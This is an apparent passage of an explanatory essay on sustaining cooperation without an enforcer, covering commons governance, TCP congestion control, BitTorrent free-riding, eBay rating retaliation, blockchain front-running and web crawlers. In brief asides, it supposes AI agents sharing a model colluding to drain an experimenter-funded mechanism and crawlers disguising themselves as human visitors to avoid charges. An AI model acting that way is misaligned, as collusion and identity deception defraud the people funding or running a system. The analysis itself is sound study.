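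A population of artificial agents may have no equivalent of these people. Designers could include agents that never defect first, but in this example those agents earn slightly less than the opportunists who defect on them in the last round. Owners who copy whatever earns most would gradually replace them with opportunists. Human participants cannot copy a more successful person's character between games, which may be one reason cooperation lasts longer among them than imitation models predict.

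### Who pays for the experiment

In Chen and Gazzale's game, what player 1 pays per unit can differ from what player 2 receives, and the experimenter covers any shortfall. Two players who trusted each other could exploit this. With α = 20 and β = 0, they could have player 1 pay 12 per unit and player 2 receive 24. Player 1 would then produce 480 units, and the pair would earn 5,760 points after penalties, compared with 3,840 in the efficient equilibrium. Production itself would be worth only 2,880 points, and the experimenter would supply the rest.

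Chen and Gazzale discouraged such collusion by changing partners at random every round. AI agents that run on the same model, or belong to the same owner, might find the scheme without first building trust. A stronger penalty makes the collusion less profitable. With β = 40, the best joint plan that leaves production to player 1 would take only 540 points from whoever funds the mechanism.

But a stronger penalty also takes more from honest players while they are still learning. If their prices differ by 4, the penalties total 320 points with β = 0 and 960 points, a quarter of the efficient total, with β = 40. The efficiency figures exclude these losses. In 22 of the 27 sessions, participants paid more into the mechanism than they received from it, and the experimenter could keep the surplus. A group that runs the mechanism itself has to give the surplus to somebody, and returning it to the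 same two players could change the incentives that made the rule work.

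## Observation of commons and networks that run without an enforcer

Outside the laboratory, a group that shares a resource has no experimenter to count contributions, collect fines or pay out what participants promise. It has to do this work itself or find somebody who will. Farmers, herders, forest users and fishers have done so for generations, and the same problem now arises in computer networks with millions of users.

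### Eight principles and 77 cases

Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that people who share a forest or a fishery could not organise themselves to protect it, so they recommended government control or private ownership. Ostrom drew on a growing number of case studies that contradicted this. The commons that had lasted did not share specific rules, so in 1990 she proposed eight broader design principles instead. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked these principles against 91 later studies and 77 individual cases. They split three of the principles in two, and counted how often communities succeeded with and without each condition:

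| Principle | Successes where the condition was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
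| 4. Monitors check the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government does not challenge the users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Governance has several layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

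Each row includes only the cases with enough information about that condition, between 22 and 63 of the 77. Leaving out the rest could exaggerate the differences, because an author who credits a community's success to its monitors is more likely to mention them.

The clearest difference is whom the monitors answer to, as two forests in Nepal illustrate. In Jylachitti, every household helped pay two people to monitor the forest, and the users supervised their work. In Dhulkhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. Overextraction was becoming a problem there by the end of the study. Supervision by users is a practical answer to Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians, because the users lose if the guards fail.

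Some communities hardly need guards. In one Peruvian irrigation system, the farmers water one section completely before moving to the next. This saves water and makes irrigation public, so anyone who takes water out of turn is easy to spot.

Penalties that start small reduce the harm of punishing somebody by mistake. Suppose an honest farmer accidentally breaks a rule in 5% of seasons. If the community expelled anyone after one violation, it would lose this farmer after 20 seasons on average. If it expelled people only after violations in two consecutive seasons, the farmer would last 420 seasons on average, while somebody who broke the rule every season would last only two.

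The evidence for graduated penalties is weaker than the evidence for accountable monitors. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, had such penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water rather than imposing sanctions.

Governments left the right to organise unchallenged in 28 of the 31 successful communities with information on this point, but also in 13 of 20 failures, so official tolerance did not guarantee success. Some successful communities also used the state's courts. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in territorial courts more than a century ago.

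Many communities also exclude outsiders. In one study of fishing villages, this was the main way to limit fishing. Outsiders have never agreed to the village's rules, so the village acts as an enforcer towards them even if its members govern one another by consent. An open online service can't exclude outsiders in this way unless it can identify its users.

Access to outside markets can weaken these arrangements, partly because people who depend less on a resource have less reason to protect it. Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems that extend beyond a single community, and they are unsure whether the principles apply there.

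### The congestion collapse of 1986

The Internet had 10,000 users by 1986, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. That was far too many for them to watch one another as neighbours along a canal can. In October of that year, the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced such collapses to the way computers sent data.

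Computers divide data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives. If no acknowledgement comes before a timer runs out, the sender resends the packet. On a busy network, packets wait in queues and acknowledgements come late. The standard timer could adapt to loads of at most 30% of capacity. Above that, senders began to resend packets that were merely delayed, and these duplicates lengthened the queues and caused further delays. Jacobson compared this to "pouring gasoline on a fire". A network can stay jammed for as long as senders keep reacting in this way, although the congestion does not wear it out.

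The remedy included a better timer and a new rule for how many packets a sender may have in transit:

1. Start with one packet, and add one for every acknowledgement. This roughly doubles the number in each round trip.
2. If a packet is lost, record half the current number as a threshold and start again from one.
3. Once the number reaches the threshold, add only one packet per round trip.

A lost packet is a public signal that the network is full, but it does not show who caused the congestion. Existing networks already produced this signal without modification.

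Halving after a loss and then growing slowly can also even out the senders' shares. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 40 packets per round trip, and one has 30 in transit while the other has 10. For simplicity, assume they halve at the same moment and skip the restart from one packet. They drop to 15 and 5, then each adds one packet per round trip, reaching 25 and 15 after ten round trips. The next loss halves these to 12.5 and 7.5, and ten round trips later they have 22.5 and 17.5. The gap halves with each loss, although neither sender has any information about the other.

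Jacobson tested the rule with four pairs of computers that sent data over the same slow link. Without the rule, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and only 75% of the link's capacity carried useful data. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the senders used the whole link. The slowest connection's speed rose from 0.5 to 4.5 kilobytes per second.

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels put the rule into the networking software of the Berkeley Unix operating system, and each sender's computer carried it out, so no authority had to impose it on each user. Users could have changed the software, but most of them had little reason to. Part of the remedy benefited the sender even if nobody else adopted it. In a test with a single connection, the old software delivered only 7 kilobytes per second because it wasted capacity on retransmissions, while the new version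 averaged 16, including its slow start.

Halving after a loss is different, because a sender that refuses gains at the others' expense. Suppose both senders in the example have reached 20 packets, and one of them stops halving. After a loss, the honest sender drops to 10, and the two senders split the freed space for ten packets equally, leaving the honest sender with 15 and the cheat with 25. After the next loss they end up with about 11 and 29. The honest sender loses a quarter of its share each time and eventually has almost nothing.

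Jacobson recognised this weakness and wrote that software at the ends of a connection can keep traffic within the network's capacity but cannot ensure that senders share it fairly. Only the gateways, where traffic from many senders meets, have enough information to do so. He expected that a gateway could protect itself by dropping most of the packets from a host that used more than its share.

Others had the same idea before and after him. According to a draft by Floyd, a 1984 proposal called for gateways to detect and "squelch" misbehaving hosts. In a 1998 draft of *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall argued that the network could no longer rely on all developers to include congestion control in their applications. In the published version, they warned of risks ranging from extreme unfairness to a new collapse, and called for routers to identify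 and restrict some of the heaviest traffic. Such routers would throttle senders without their consent, so Floyd and Fall wanted to back up the voluntary rule with enforcement.

The rule has nonetheless lasted. In *Congestion Control Principles*, Floyd (2000) called it one of the keys to the Internet's success, even though more and more applications were choosing not to use the protocol that contained it. Later versions also respond to other signals. TCP Vegas, a 1994 design described in Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, treats growing delays as a warning before any packets are lost.

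### How much a partner will tolerate

BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, uses reciprocity to deal with free-riders. People who want the same file form a swarm and send each other pieces of it. A user would save capacity by downloading without uploading, so each user's program favours partners that upload to it. The programs apply this version of tit-for-tat themselves, without a central record of who has contributed. By January 2007, an estimated 80 million people had a copy of the software, according to *BitTyrant makes a turbulent entry into digital filesharing* (2007), a University of Washington press release.

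BitTorrent's reciprocation rule discourages users from uploading nothing, but not from uploading less. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007) found that all users contribute some capacity that does not directly speed up their own downloads. Suppose a user sends 20 units to each of five partners, but each would still reciprocate for 12. The user could send each of them 12 and use the freed capacity to send 12 to each of three new partners, receiving data from eight partners instead of five while uploading slightly less in total.

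The team built a program called BitTyrant to exploit this slack. It follows the same protocol as other BitTorrent programs and differs only in how it decides what to send to whom. On real swarms, a user who could upload one megabit per second typically downloaded 70% faster with it.

A user gains by switching to BitTyrant whether or not others also switch, but Piatek and colleagues found that average performance in a swarm can fall if everyone does. BitTyrant revealed this social dilemma, which had been hidden because the original program gave more than it had to. In laboratory experiments, people who were willing to contribute often gave slightly less than others did. A program can do this more precisely because it can find out how little each partner will accept.

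The download speeds measured in these experiments show what users could gain by switching, but not how many switched. They therefore cannot confirm the press release's prediction that many BitTorrent users might be about to upgrade. As with congestion control, a generous default can last if few people bother to replace it. AI agents might compare alternatives and switch much more readily.

### Ratings that traders are afraid to give

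BitTorrent users can respond to a partner during a download, but a buyer on the online marketplace eBay usually pays a stranger before the goods arrive and may never deal with that seller again. The site therefore publishes ratings from earlier trades. Until 2007, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and every rating became visible as soon as it was submitted. eBay kept the record but depended on traders to supply honest ratings.

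*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 completed trades. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of trades, but both did in 64%. Sellers often waited for the buyer to rate first. When both ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

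Retaliation was rare, with mutual bad ratings in about 1% of the trades that both sides rated. But the threat of it could silence unhappy buyers, many of whom also sold goods and needed a good record. Of users with at least one rating, 67% had a perfect record, although an estimate that Bolton and colleagues cite suggests that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of trades.

Forbidding sellers to rate buyers would have ended retaliation, but it would also have ended the reciprocal praise that helps put successful trades on record. The team therefore compared the old system with two alternatives in a laboratory market with 192 students. In the "blind" system, nobody saw the other side's rating before submitting their own. In the other, buyers could add a detailed rating of the seller, but sellers could not give one in return.

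| | Old system | Blind ratings | Extra ratings by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that buyers rated | About 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Trades that sellers rated | About 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | About 50% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Change in the value that trade created | – | +16%, could be chance | +27% |

The old system realised only 47% of the possible value, partly because sellers delivered poor quality. Both alternatives made a seller's score more informative, but only the extra ratings led to a statistically clear increase in value.

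In spring 2007, eBay adopted a version of the extra ratings. Buyers could now rate sellers on four points, such as the accuracy of the description, and sellers saw only averages. In the first months, about 15% of the buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed ratings still gave a positive public one. They had reason to be cautious, since sellers retaliated in 47% of cases when buyers with equally low detailed ratings gave a negative public rating, compared with 0.4% when the public rating was positive.

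The redesign left another way to manipulate ratings. Traders could agree to withdraw them, so a seller could give a bad rating to bargain for the removal of one they had received. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels returned to this problem in a 2018 paper on the "strategic gaming" of withdrawal. Many models of reputation assume an honest record, but on eBay that record was itself a public good, which each trader had a reason to distort or to leave others to provide.

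### Promises on a blockchain

eBay can alter its rating system whenever it likes. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so that no single company controls it. It can also run smart contracts. The ten-signer contract, which takes effect only if all ten players sign, could work as follows:

1. Somebody publishes a program on the ledger. It releases the deposits for the public good if ten arrive by the deadline, and otherwise returns them.
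2. Each player sends a deposit in a signed message, called a transaction.
3. A *block producer* selects waiting transactions, puts them in order and adds them to the ledger as a block.
4. The other computers run the program on the same transactions in the same order, and reject the block if its result is wrong.

No player can take back its deposit early unless the program allows it, and the players do not need a court to make the program pay. But the third step gives the block producer considerable power. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how block producers can inspect other people's transactions, simulate the results and insert their own transactions where they profit most. The industry calls the money they can make this way *maximal extractable value*.

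For example, suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 dollars and 1,000 tokens. It sets its prices so that the two amounts, multiplied together, always give a million. A user who pays in 100 dollars should receive about 91 tokens. A block producer who sees this order coming can act first:

| Order | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The block producer pays in 100 dollars | It receives about 91 tokens, and the price rises |
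| 2 | The user pays in 100 dollars | The user receives about 76 tokens |
| 3 | The block producer sells its 91 tokens | It receives about 118 dollars |

The block producer gains about 18 dollars and the user gets 17% fewer tokens, although the exchange's program has worked exactly as written. The user can limit the loss by setting a minimum of, say, 90 tokens, so that the purchase fails if somebody else has moved the price too far. A block producer could also attack the ten-signer contract by leaving out the tenth deposit until the deadline has passed.

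Cryptography can close some of these gaps. Bidders in an auction can submit locked bids and open them only after bidding has ended, which stops the auctioneer from inventing a bid just below the highest one. But bidders then need a reason to open bids they regret, such as a deposit they would otherwise lose.

Sun and colleagues put the incentives at stake on blockchains at between several million and billions of dollars, and cite one exploit that caused a loss of 20 million. These figures give an idea of the temptation but do not measure users' total losses. Several of the researchers work for organisations that build or invest in the technology, including Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, so they have an interest in its adoption but no obvious reason to exaggerate its flaws.

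They also point out that a contract is only as reliable as the information it receives. An agent could prove cryptographically that it ran a particular model, but in 2023 such a proof multiplied the computing time by 10 to 20, even for models as small as GPT-2. Most systems instead assume that participants are honest and penalise those caught breaking the rules. This fails when a participant can gain more from a single violation than it would lose to the penalty.

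### Crawlers and agent registries

Websites that face automated crawlers have a problem similar to the congestion of 1986. Willis and colleagues cite outages at code-hosting sites, which are evidence that crawlers can overload a site, but not that any particular rule would prevent overload.

Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Like congestion control, it relies on voluntary compliance. A crawler could also follow Jacobson's rule and halve its request rate whenever a site slows down. But it has less reason to hold back than a sender on a shared connection, because a sender that jams its own connection delays its own data, while a crawler that overloads one small site can collect pages elsewhere in the meantime.

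A site can refuse requests or charge for them, but either way it must recognise who is asking. Suppose a page is worth 3 cents to a crawler and the site charges 2. A crawler that identifies itself gains 1 cent per page, while one that passes for a human visitor gains 3. The charge falls on honest crawlers and gives them a reason to disguise themselves, unless the site can detect the disguise or offers paying crawlers something better, such as faster access.

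Registries that record identities, ratings and payment details could help a site tell agents apart. Sun and colleagues doubt that checking identities will work well, because one owner can run many agents under different names more easily than a person can pose as many people. A registry that lets agents rate each other would also have to deal with retaliatory ratings, as eBay did. An owner who can register both parties to a trade can invent good ratings without any real customers.

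Researchers could test whether a registry or charging scheme reduces overload by comparing a site's outages and server load before and after it adopts the scheme, along with the share of requests that still come from agents it cannot identify. A comparison with similar sites that did not adopt the scheme would help rule out a general change in crawler traffic as the cause. The scheme's launch is not evidence that it reduces overload, and neither is the number of agents that sign up, since one owner can register thousands.

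### Failures that leave no record

Observers rarely see all the groups that tried a rule, because a commons that fails may leave behind no committee, rule book or willing witnesses. *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management* (2010), an editorial in a conservation journal, suggests that about as many community schemes have failed as have succeeded.

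Missing records can make a useless rule look effective. Suppose 100 communities adopt a rule, 100 do not, and half of each group fails. If researchers overlook the rule in 25 of the 50 failed communities that had it, they will calculate a success rate of 67% with the rule (50 of 75) and 40% without it (50 of 125).

Communities also choose their rules. Suppose half of all communities have members who trust each other, and 80% of these succeed, compared with 20% of the rest. If three quarters of the trusting communities adopt graduated penalties but one quarter of the others do, 65% of adopters and 35% of non-adopters succeed, even if the penalties have no effect. In the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, the figures for graduated penalties were 65% and 25%.

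The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A study of 95 community-managed forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forests were already in poor condition.

Networks and online markets offer better evidence when a rule changes on a known date. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, switched to blind ratings in May 2005. The correlation between the ratings that buyers and programmers gave each other averaged 0.62 over the 15 months before the switch and 0.21 over the 21 months after it. The site's other rules stayed the same, so the drop is hard to explain by the kind of people who used it. But average ratings did not change significantly and programmers received fewer ratings, so it is unclear whether the switch helped buyers choose better programmers.
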